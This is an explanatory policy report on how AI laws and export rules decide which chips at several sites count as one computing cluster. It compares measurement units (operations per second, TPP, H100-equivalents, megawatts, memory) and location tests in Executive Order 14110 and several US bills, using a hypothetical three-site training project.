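# How regulators decide when AI chips at several sites count as one cluster

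## Background: AI clusters and why it matters what counts as one

An AI cluster is a large group of specialised processors that share a network and can work together to train or run an AI model. The largest clusters cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as a medium-sized city, so few companies can build them. Lawmakers who want to monitor or limit advanced AI have therefore often targeted the hardware. They set a threshold for computing capacity and place duties on anyone who exceeds it.

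Every such law also needs an aggregation rule, which determines which chips to add together when comparing the total with the threshold. Deciding which chips to include is easy when they are all in one building that a single company owns, runs and uses. It is harder when a company spreads its chips over several towns, owns half of a building through a joint venture, or rents machines from a competitor.

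### From chip to campus

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) catalogues some 500 large systems and uses a test for chips missing from existing lists. The test considers whether a chip supports the short number formats common in training, has circuits that only multiply matrices, has memory fast enough to keep those circuits busy, and has already been used to train a notable model. The last condition suits a historical catalogue better than a law, since a brand-new chip would fail it.

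Chips sit in servers, which are computers in metal cases that slide into racks. A common server design holds eight H100s, the Nvidia chip this report uses to measure capacity, so 60,000 H100s fill 7,500 servers. Cables and switches join the servers into a network. When a company trains a model, groups of chips each take a slice of the training data and calculate how the model's internal numbers should change. They exchange their results, update the model and start the next round. A training run takes a great many rounds, and chips on a slow network spend much of their time waiting for results.

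A site is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that houses computing hardware. People in the industry usually call a site with several buildings a campus.

Engineers use "cluster" loosely, for any set of networked machines that can share a job, but lawmakers need a stricter definition. In a law, a cluster is the set of AI chips that the rule counts as one machine or one facility, and two laws can define that set differently for the same hardware. Researchers also have to choose a definition. Pilz and colleagues counted chips as one AI supercomputer only if they stood "on a contiguous campus", and measured its capacity by adding up the chips' advertised top speeds. The largest system they found in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 AI chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. The speed of the leading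 systems had been doubling every nine months. At that pace, the largest system at the end of 2026 would be about five times as fast as Colossus.

A company might split its hardware between sites to get enough electricity, whether or not it also hopes to stay under a threshold. Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if the trends held, the leading AI system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. They expected that companies might respond by spreading a training run over several locations.

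### A rate and a total

Two easily confused quantities in AI law both count operations. JOLT Digest, a publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, explains that an operation is one basic calculation with two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The training total is the number of operations used to train a model, from start to finish. Hardware capacity is the number of operations a set of chips can do each second, so it relates to the training total as speed does to distance.

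One H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and an H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whatever chip supplies it. A site with 60,000 H100-equivalents can do about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At full speed, it would reach a training total of 10²⁶ operations in 19.5 days. A cluster of 5,000 would take 234 days. Real runs take longer because no chip sustains its advertised speed, but the ratio between the two times stays the same. A small cluster can still reach a very large training total if it runs long enough.

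Laws about AI models mostly use the total amount of computation used in training. New York's RAISE Act, in the version summarised in National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The governor later signed the act with amendments. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) sets out the case for this approach. A model's capabilities tend to increase with the training total, though with occasional surprising leaps. A developer can also estimate the total before training, and a regulator can verify it afterwards.

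Location hardly matters when counting the operations used to train a model. Operations in Texas and Ohio are added together if they went into the same model. A rule about hardware isn't tied to a particular model, and it may have to apply before anyone has decided what to train, so regulators must specify which chips count as one cluster.

### What turns on the count

Reporting is the mildest duty that can depend on what counts as one cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed reporting rules for both AI models and computing clusters in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies above certain technical thresholds would have had to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's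 *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The proposal rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Such reports could fill a gap, since Pilz and colleagues estimated that their catalogue, built from public sources, captured only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment written for the Future of Life Institute on the proposal, wanted the government to go further and keep a registry of chips so that it could track large aggregations of hardware. A registry would show who has which chips, but someone would still have to decide which entries make up one aggregation.

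Miscounting has more serious consequences when a rule caps the number of chips. The US export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, gave each country in its middle tier a quota of roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. A country could double its quota through assurances between governments, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The rule essentially aggregated chips by country, so officials did not need to decide whether two data centres in the same country formed one cluster. They would need to decide this under a cap on individual facilities, because the cap's effect would depend on whether a company that had reached the limit in one building could put up another across the road with its own separate limit.

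The definition of a cluster also determines where security duties and inspections apply. If a law requires guards, hardened networks and customer checks at every large cluster, a site just outside the definition doesn't need them, even if it holds a copy of the same model as a protected site nearby. An inspector whose powers extend to "the cluster" can enter only the buildings that count as part of it.

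The boundary also affects who has to comply, because three different parties may stand behind one rack of chips:

- The owner has title to the chips.
- The operator runs the site.
- The tenant rents the capacity and decides what runs on it.

Lawmakers have proposed or imposed duties on the firms that build, own or operate AI data centres and on those that train models. One state bill in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* requires information from data centre owners or "developers", which here means the firms that build the premises. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have required operators of a "computing cluster" to check customers who bought enough capacity to train a very large model. New York's act applies to the company that trained the model, which may own no chips. A package of proposals that Senator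 Mark Warner published in July 2026 is broader, and the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) warns of consequences for AI developers, data centre operators, utilities and lenders.

The number of chips counted can depend on whether the owner or the tenant is the one counting. An owner can count its own chips but may not know that its tenant has rented just as many elsewhere. The tenant knows about all the chips it uses, though it may not have the right to let an inspector into the sites.

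### The Center for AI Policy's model bills

The phrase "major AI hardware cluster" comes from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington non-profit that pressed Congress for binding AI safety law. The Center drafted two model bills, complete texts that a legislator could adopt or adapt. It announced the first, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The bill would have created a federal agency, required developers of high-risk systems to apply for permits and set up monitoring of AI hardware. No member of Congress had sponsored it when it came out.

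In the 2024 text, the phrase appears in the rulemaking clause, which would have let the head of the new agency "update or modify any of the technical thresholds" in the bill's definitions. Besides "major AI hardware cluster", the clause lists the bill's terms for high-performance chips and for developers that use a lot of computing. Its stated purpose was to keep the definitions adequate as technology changed, such as through gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that produce the same model with fewer operations.

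That clause addresses critics' complaint that Congress was writing technical numbers into statute that would soon be out of date. It would also have given an official considerable discretion. Changing what counts as a single cluster can bring in just as many companies as lowering the threshold, but less visibly, because the number stays the same.

Under the 2024 bill, whether two sites counted as one collection of hardware could have determined whether a company needed a new permit. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the bill by the blogger thezvi, a hardware permit covered one specific collection of hardware, and anyone who wanted to substantially change, add to or supplement that collection had to apply again. If a company with a permit for one data centre opened a second a few kilometres away and linked them with a fast cable, it would have had to apply again if the two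 counted as one collection, but otherwise the first permit would have been unaffected. The decision on a permit would also have taken into account the applicant's plans for checking customers, cybersecurity and preventing chip theft, so the boundary of the collection also determined how much hardware those plans had to protect. Thezvi asked "Can we say what counts here?" about the section on monitoring high-performance hardware, though he approved of its specificity.

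He also printed an objection from a reader, Jules Robins, who thought the bill did not address the possibility of training a frontier model without a single stockpile of specialised chips. Robins was thinking of something like SETI@home, in which volunteers lent their home computers to the search for alien signals. Thezvi shared the worry but expected such methods to stay highly inefficient, and hard to scale up to dangerous models, for some time. His answer is reasonable for decentralised training, where many parties contribute chips and nobody coordinates them centrally. It is less convincing for multi-site training, where one company coordinates a few large sites over links it has paid for. Pilz and colleagues were considering this second arrangement a year later, when they wrote about companies running short of power.

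The Center's second bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, had a narrower scope. Center for AI Policy (2025) describes an exemption for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and permits that a developer would need before deploying a frontier system. The bill also included minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and customer checks at AI data centres. A developer's spending is easy to add up across sites, but the security standards apply to data centres, so it again matters whether chips at several sites count as one cluster.

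Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes the second bill as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was then discussing, but also as roughly the minimum that safety required. The Center has since nearly shut down for lack of funding, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*. Its bills are still useful examples because they attach many different duties to hardware.

### The three-site project

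We can compare aggregation rules by applying them to the same hypothetical case, in which Company X is training one AI model on chips at three sites.

| Site | Distance | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | Company X | 60,000 | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| B | 8 km from A | Joint venture: half X, half investment fund Y | 50,000 | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| C | 900 km from A | Cloud company Z, which leases the capacity to X | 30,000 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ |
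| All three | | | 140,000 | 13.9 × 10¹⁹ |

A 10-terabit-per-second link joins A and B, and a 200-gigabit-per-second link joins B and C. A and C have no direct link, so traffic between them passes through B.

The link between A and B is fifty times faster than the link between B and C. A model with a trillion internal numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 terabits. Sending a full set of changes for that model takes 1.6 seconds between A and B and 80 seconds between B and C. Even the faster link has little capacity by data-centre standards. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server has a 400-gigabit network port for each chip, so the connection to Site C carries half as much as one chip's port. X can still train across all three sites if it has C exchange results less often.

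Site B is the difficult one to classify by ownership, because X owns exactly half of the joint venture and it is unclear who runs the building from day to day. Real ventures can be at least as complicated. AMD (2025) announced one with the network equipment maker Cisco and HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. The partners plan to build up to 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030, beginning with 100 megawatts. At Colossus's ratio of power to chips, 100 megawatts would supply about 67,000 chips, somewhat more than Site B has. In that first phase, AMD is to supply the processors, Cisco other equipment and HUMAIN the data centre capacity, and all three companies are investors in the venture.

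Site C is a clearer case of leasing. Z owns the chips, and X decides what they do. A law based only on legal ownership would attribute C to Z, and might count it together with other Z data centres that have nothing to do with this model.

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second. No single site reaches that figure, and neither does A with C or B with C. A and B together exceed it, at about 1.09 × 10²⁰, as do all three sites combined. X therefore has a cluster above the threshold only if the rule counts A and B together, even though they have different owners and are separated by 8 km of other people's land.

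Draft legislation already contains parts of the possible answers. A bill put before the Massachusetts Legislature defines a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected" by data centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that if one machine connects to a second and the second to a third, the first and third also count as connected. The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, defines "affiliate" in terms of control. Broadly, a company's affiliates are the companies it controls, the companies that control it, and those that share a controlling parent with it.

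Lawmakers can choose among four tests, or combine them:

- Same place: chips count together if they stand on one site.
- Fast network: chips count together if links above a stated speed connect them.
- Shared workload: chips count together if they work on the same job, such as one training run.
- Common ownership or control: chips count together if one company, with its affiliates, owns or controls them.

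## How computing capacity is measured and added up

To compare a set of chips with a threshold, a regulator needs a measure of their combined computing capacity. The usual method is to multiply a chip's advertised top speed by the number of chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, does this for any cluster whose owner hasn't published a figure. The result doesn't account for the network, so two chips in one server count the same as two chips 900 km apart. Distance and connections affect the total only through the aggregation rule, which determines which chips are counted together.

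### Operations per second

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ "integer or floating-point operations" per second. Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers work like scientific notation. The theoretical maximum is the speed the chips would reach if all their arithmetic circuits were always busy. Anyone with a datasheet and a chip count can work it out, and an owner can't reduce it by pointing to slow software or idle machines. This figure overstates what a cluster achieves in practice, especially one with a poor network.

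A more serious difficulty is that a chip's top speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes, meaning how many bits represent each one. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible values, while an 8-bit format has only 256. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them each second. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training in the late 2010s and have since moved partly to 8-bit. The researchers could not date the second change because developers seldom disclose the precision they use.

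Sparsity also affects the advertised speed. A matrix is sparse if many of its entries are zero, and a chip can save time by skipping those entries. Nvidia's recent chips can do this when at least two in every group of four entries are zero, and the H100 datasheet lists speeds that assume this pattern, which are twice the speeds for dense matrices. Most training uses dense matrices, so it can't run at the doubled speed.

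The number of H100s needed to reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second depends on the precision used and whether sparsity is counted. At 16 bits without sparsity, each H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so reaching the threshold takes about 101,000 chips. The table applies three possible readings of the threshold to Company X's three-site project.

| Reading of the threshold | H100s needed | Site A | Site B | Site C |
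|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 101,000 | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 5.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit, dense | 50,500 | 1.19 × 10²⁰ | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 25,300 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

At 16-bit precision, X is over the threshold only if Sites A and B count as one cluster. At 8-bit precision, Site A is over the threshold by itself and Site B is 1 per cent below it. X then has a covered cluster under any aggregation rule, and the rule determines only whether the other two sites are part of that cluster. If sparsity also counts, each of the three sites is over the threshold by itself.

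The range is wider for newer chips. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* lists the speeds of Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 data-centre chip. At 16 bits, Rubin performs 4,000 trillion operations per second, so 25,000 chips reach 10²⁰ operations per second. At 8 bits, in floating-point formats, it performs 17,500 trillion, so about 5,700 chips are enough. For Rubin's 4-bit format, Nvidia advertises 35,000 trillion in training and 50,000 trillion in inference (running a finished model). At the inference speed, 2,000 chips are enough, which fill 28 racks, compared with about 350 racks at 16 bits.

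Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputing hardware, assumes that the inference figure includes sparsity. Even "8-bit" is not precise enough, because Rubin performs only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, so reaching 10²⁰ with those operations would take 400,000 chips. The executive order's word "maximum" suggests using the highest speed, but the order referred to capacity for training AI, so a company could argue that a speed advertised for inference doesn't count. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal removed part of the ambiguity by adding the words "without sparsity".

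Other US rules state the precision, without which two thresholds in operations per second can't be compared. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines a "supercomputer" as a system within a set volume that reaches 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. The 32-bit limit is 500 times lower than 10²⁰, but reaching it takes about 1,540 Rubin chips, about one-sixteenth of the 25,000 needed to reach 10²⁰ at 16 bits.

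### Total Processing Performance

US export controls on individual chips include precision in the unit itself. Total Processing Performance (TPP) has the following formula, set out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second. Each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If the chip's score differs between precisions, the exporter uses the highest. The exporter must use speeds for dense matrices.

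An H100 performs 495 trillion of these calculations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it performs twice as many, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. Site A therefore has about 950 million TPP at either precision. The threshold of 10²⁰ at 16 bits equals 1.6 billion TPP.

The formula can understate computing capacity because it gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. A company that can train almost as good a model with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones gets nearly twice as much useful work from the same TPP. The formula can also overstate capacity. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits, so it counts as almost nine H100s, even for a company that trains at 16 bits and gets the work of four.

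Export licence applicants calculate total processing performance (TPP) by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance website. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) uses these totals to limit some sales. The total TPP of a given product exported to China and Macau may be no more than half the total that US customers have received. Adding up TPP works for quotas because they don't depend on which chips work together.

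For more than a decade, US officials measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, with a formula that gave credit for operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had become good at these operations because multimedia software used them. The Bureau of Industry and Security found in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that counting them overstated scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. The 2006 formula counted only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, which excluded the short-number arithmetic that is now the main purpose of an AI chip. It also multiplied the total by 0.9 for vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other machines, to reflect their typical performance on real work.

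### H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is easier to picture than a billion TPP, but converting other chips into H100s again depends on precision. Epoch AI uses the H100's 8-bit speed in its database of GPU clusters and warns that the unit "isn't a well defined measurement". The database lists Frontier, a US government supercomputer with 37,632 AMD chips, as 7,283 H100-equivalents. Those chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so comparing 16-bit speeds instead gives about 14,600. For Rubin, the 8-bit figure is higher than the 16-bit one.

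A law can avoid this problem by stating the speed directly, such as 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. The unit would then keep its meaning after Nvidia stopped making H100s. It would still leave out memory and networking because it measures only speed.

### Electrical power

A data centre's power use is harder to hide than its chips. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and an inspector could use much the same method without entering the building. A limit in megawatts also avoids arguments about which numerical precision to use when measuring chip performance.

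Pilz and colleagues convert chips to megawatts by multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by one factor for the rest of the computing equipment and another for cooling and electrical losses. The 60,000 H100s at Site A are rated at 700 watts each, or 42 megawatts in total. Epoch AI's factor of 1.82 for other equipment raises this to 76 megawatts, and adding 10 per cent for cooling and electrical losses brings it to 84. With the equipment factor of 2.03 that Pilz and colleagues used, the result is 94 megawatts.

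A law would have to specify which of these power figures it uses. The 76 megawatts is power for the computing equipment, the 84 megawatts is power for the whole facility, and a utility's bill would show a lower figure. Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres need 20 to 50 per cent more power than their computing equipment alone, and that they draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average.

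The main weakness of a limit set in megawatts is that it measures the power a site uses, not the computing it does. Pilz and colleagues found that the computing AI supercomputers do per watt grew by 34% a year. At that rate, a fixed power limit would allow twice as much computing after about two and a half years. Chips of the same period also differ in efficiency. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 1,037 megawatts of power for computing and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824, but Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has about a quarter more computing capacity. A megawatt limit would also catch data centres full of ordinary servers unless lawmakers excluded them.

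### Why some proposals add a memory limit

A chip with slow arithmetic can still be valuable if it has plenty of fast memory. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's internal numbers from memory again and again, and the time this takes often matters more than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H20 was powerful for inference (running a trained model), but it was slow enough at arithmetic to escape most US export controls when the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined it in *The H20 Problem*. The paper pointed out that developers now also use inference to build models, for example to produce training data.

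Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, an application to export a chip to China or Macau can get case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the chip and its memory. Before its 2006 reform, the bureau considered formulas that included memory but rejected them because they were hard to define or required data that manufacturers kept secret. The 2026 rule defines memory bandwidth in detail and requires an independent laboratory to check the chips before export.

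Other proposals limit memory capacity, which is how much data the chips can hold. A draft international agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) recommends also covering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. The concern is that someone could train a large model on many small clusters, each below the speed limit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that in the usual method of training over the internet, each participating group of chips holds a full copy of the model. A memory limit therefore restricts the size of the model that small, unregistered clusters can train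 together.

The extra limit on memory matters because memory and speed don't rise together. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, the H200 has almost exactly the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of memory compared with 80. Sixteen H200s would stay within the speed limit, but the memory limit would allow only nine.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also thinks a memory limit might be enough to deal with this kind of training. If it were not, governments could lower the size at which clusters need monitoring, but that would make tracking hardware harder and more intrusive. Memory hardly matters for a threshold near 10²⁰, since any cluster that large has far more than 1,280 gigabytes.

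### Installed and planned capacity

A data centre fills up over months, so the total depends on when the chips are counted and whether they must be working. Epoch AI's cluster database treats a system as operational once more than 80 per cent of its chips are available. Suppose a rule counts Sites A and B together at 16-bit precision, and 40,000 of Site B's 50,000 chips (80 per cent) are running. The two sites then have 100,000 working H100s, about 1,000 short of the threshold. If the rule counts all the chips in the building, or all those on order, X is already over the threshold.

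Planned capacity gives a regulator more warning, and a construction permit can hardly be based on anything else. But plans change. Pilz and colleagues excluded 113 planned systems from their analysis, and the venture between AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN has announced a gigawatt while starting with a tenth of that. If X had to report only planned capacity, an inspector might visit an empty hall. A rule can require both planned and installed capacity to be reported, with the planned date for each expansion, and apply security duties only to what is installed.

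A single count also goes out of date. In comments on the US supercomputer rules, one respondent called Chinese installations a "moving target" because an operator could buy a system below the limit and quietly upgrade it later with equipment from another supplier. The respondent wanted a published list of known supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it would continue to name organisations connected with supercomputers, and that exporters should review the information they received in the normal course of business. That may be reasonable for sellers, who don't see the machine after delivery. But operators know when they add chips, so a law that applies to them can require a new count after every upgrade.

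### How fixed thresholds age

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, which was beyond the largest AI clusters when President Biden signed it in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the leading data centres of mid-2024 at 100,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the threshold when operations are counted at 16-bit precision. Colossus had twice that capacity by March 2025. In late 2026, the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about fifteen times the threshold. That is about seven times the capacity of Colossus in March 2025, whereas the earlier trend implied a fivefold increase by the end of 2026.

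| Site, late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 14.6 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 10.1 |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 8.1 |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 7.6 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 7.6 |

The multiples assume the H100's 16-bit speed. Epoch AI measures whole sites, which may not be single clusters because their buildings may not share a network. Even so, the 10²⁰ threshold no longer captures only the largest facilities. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI covers average about 159 megawatts of computing power, and a site of that size would exceed the threshold at the ratio of chips to power of any of the five sites above. The threshold remains high elsewhere. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* estimates that all of Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

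Lawmakers who want to monitor only the leading companies would have to raise the computing threshold regularly. Export officials did this for computers, raising the main control level from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998 and increasing it several more times. But they left the limit in a related provision at 500 MTOPS because, as the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted, it was "repeatedly overlooked".

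If the aim is to prevent anyone from training a model with dangerous abilities, the capacity threshold should fall over time, even if the largest clusters keep growing. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a cluster one-ninth the size could train an equally capable model in the same time two years later.

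A relative threshold would at least rise as the largest clusters grow. Pilz and colleagues included a system in their catalogue if it had at least 1 per cent of the leading system's speed. One per cent of Colossus 2 is about 14,750 H100-equivalents, and each of X's three sites is above that. A 10 per cent threshold would be 147,500, and X would fall below it even with all three sites added together. Companies would also need to know the size of the world's largest cluster to tell whether the law applied to them, and its owner might prefer to keep that secret.

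## Physical location as the test

Under a location test, chips count together if they are in the same place. A threshold in operations per second or megawatts then applies to everything inside a boundary that an inspector could walk around. It is difficult to decide how large an area counts as one place. Lawmakers and researchers have variously treated a room, a building, a campus and a group of neighbouring campuses as one unit. Company X's largest cluster has 60,000 H100-equivalents if the unit is a campus, and up to 110,000 if neighbouring campuses count as one.

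### Executive Order 14110

The best-known location test was in the now-revoked Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing powerful AI models and, separately, from holders of large computing clusters.

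The duty to report clusters applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster. "Possess" is broader than "own", since a firm may have machines in its hall that belong to a leasing company. But a customer who rents computing over the internet neither owns nor possesses the machines. On the most natural reading, the cloud company Z, not X, would have had to report Site C.

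Each report had to disclose that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The order didn't require reports to identify the tenant or the workload, although its wording left the department room to ask for more. Officials could have noticed from the addresses that two reported clusters were close together, but they would have had no addresses for clusters below the threshold, where counting sites together matters most.

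The order left the technical definition of a cluster to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to update it regularly. It also supplied a default definition for the meantime, with three conditions:

- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second "transitively connected" them.
- They had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

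A cluster had to meet all three conditions, so slow links could divide one data centre into several clusters, but even a very fast link couldn't join two data centres into one cluster. X's 10-terabit link between Sites A and B therefore didn't make them a single cluster. At 16-bit precision, no site reached the threshold alone, so nobody had to report any of the three sites.

The order defined neither "datacenter" nor "co-located", so it was unclear whether a campus with several buildings counted as one data centre. Suppose a company had 55,000 H100s in each of two halls on either side of a car park. It had a reportable cluster of 1.09 × 10²⁰ operations per second if the campus was one data centre, but nothing to report if each hall was a separate one.

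A separate part of the order dealt with foreign hackers' use of American cloud services. It directed the Secretary to propose regulations that would make US cloud providers report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of these services would have had to give the US provider the same information. By default, the requirement covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the same three conditions.

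A training run spread over several data centres therefore fell outside the default wording, unless one of the data centres was large enough alone. A foreign customer could have rented 140,000 H100s in three data centres the size of Sites A, B and C. At full speed, those chips would have passed 10²⁶ operations in just over eight days, and no provider would have had to report the run. If one of the data centres had reached 10²⁰ operations per second, the government could have argued that the customer trained the model on a covered cluster, since part of the run took place there.

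The order's default for AI developers had no such gap because it covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were. It may be fair to ask less of a cloud provider that can't see what its customer rents elsewhere, but the default for cloud providers also left out the case in which one provider rents out all three sites.

### A room, a building or a campus

Biden's Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), offered federal land for AI data centres. It defined "data center" to cover a facility of "one or more permanent or semi-permanent structures" in a fixed location, and also "a dedicated space within such structure". Under this wording, a campus of ten buildings could be one data centre, and so could one locked hall in a shared building. A company that leased two halls in the same building could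 argue that it had two data centres.

The order set no numerical threshold for a "frontier AI data center", its term for the most powerful sites. It defined one as an AI data centre that could develop a model roughly matching the state of the art "within a reasonable time frame". This definition doesn't need updating as chips improve, but it can miss training spread across several sites. If X needed all three sites to finish its model in a reasonable time, none of them would be a frontier data centre. This mattered little for the order's purpose, since the government was choosing plots of land with suitable terrain and nearby power lines.

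The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a defunct Senate bill, used wording similar to Executive Order 14110 but left out "in a single datacenter". It defined a "covered data center" as a set of "physically co-located machines" with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, "including those connected by data center networking" at over 100 gigabits per second to train the models the bill covered.

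The meaning depends on what "those" refers to. If it refers to the co-located machines, chips in one place count together whether or not they share a fast network, and the networking phrase is redundant. If it refers to other machines, distant chips count as long as the link is fast enough, and X has a covered data centre of 140,000 H100s. The first reading fits the grammar better, but courts are reluctant to treat part of a statute as redundant, so a regulator could have argued for the second.

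The bill would have required the owner of a covered data centre to report its location and the owner's name, with fines of up to $1 million a day for non-compliance. It didn't require the owner to report computing capacity, so officials could not have used the reports to add up capacity across sites. The bill's duties on AI developers depended on the total computation used in training, so a developer couldn't have avoided them by splitting a training run between sites.

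Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. A summary of the bill, *Section by Section*, describes an AI data centre as "a facility or connected facilities", but the bill itself sets three conditions. First, the buildings and equipment must be on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". Second, they must have the same owner or operator, counting companies under common control as one. Third, they must either run or develop AI models "at scale", or have a power capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or racks that can each draw 20 kilowatts.

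Whether A and B are one data centre under the Moratorium Act depends partly on the meaning of "otherwise connected", which the bill doesn't explain. If a data cable is enough, nearly every data centre in the country is connected to every other, and the location condition excludes almost nothing. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the specific words before it, here "contiguous" and "adjacent", which both describe land. On that reading, a private road or power line between A and B might connect them, but a data cable would not.

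The 20-megawatt figure is also not a strict minimum. A smaller site still counts as an AI data centre if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", another phrase the bill leaves undefined. A company that built a row of 19-megawatt halls for AI would still have to show that none of them developed or ran models at scale.

Senator Ed Markey's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* uses the same words about connected sites, with a threshold of 50 megawatts, but does not require common ownership. If two unrelated companies ran 30-megawatt AI halls on adjoining plots, the halls could together count as one 60-megawatt AI data centre. The bill requires an annual report from the entity that operates an AI data centre, but neither company would operate both halls.

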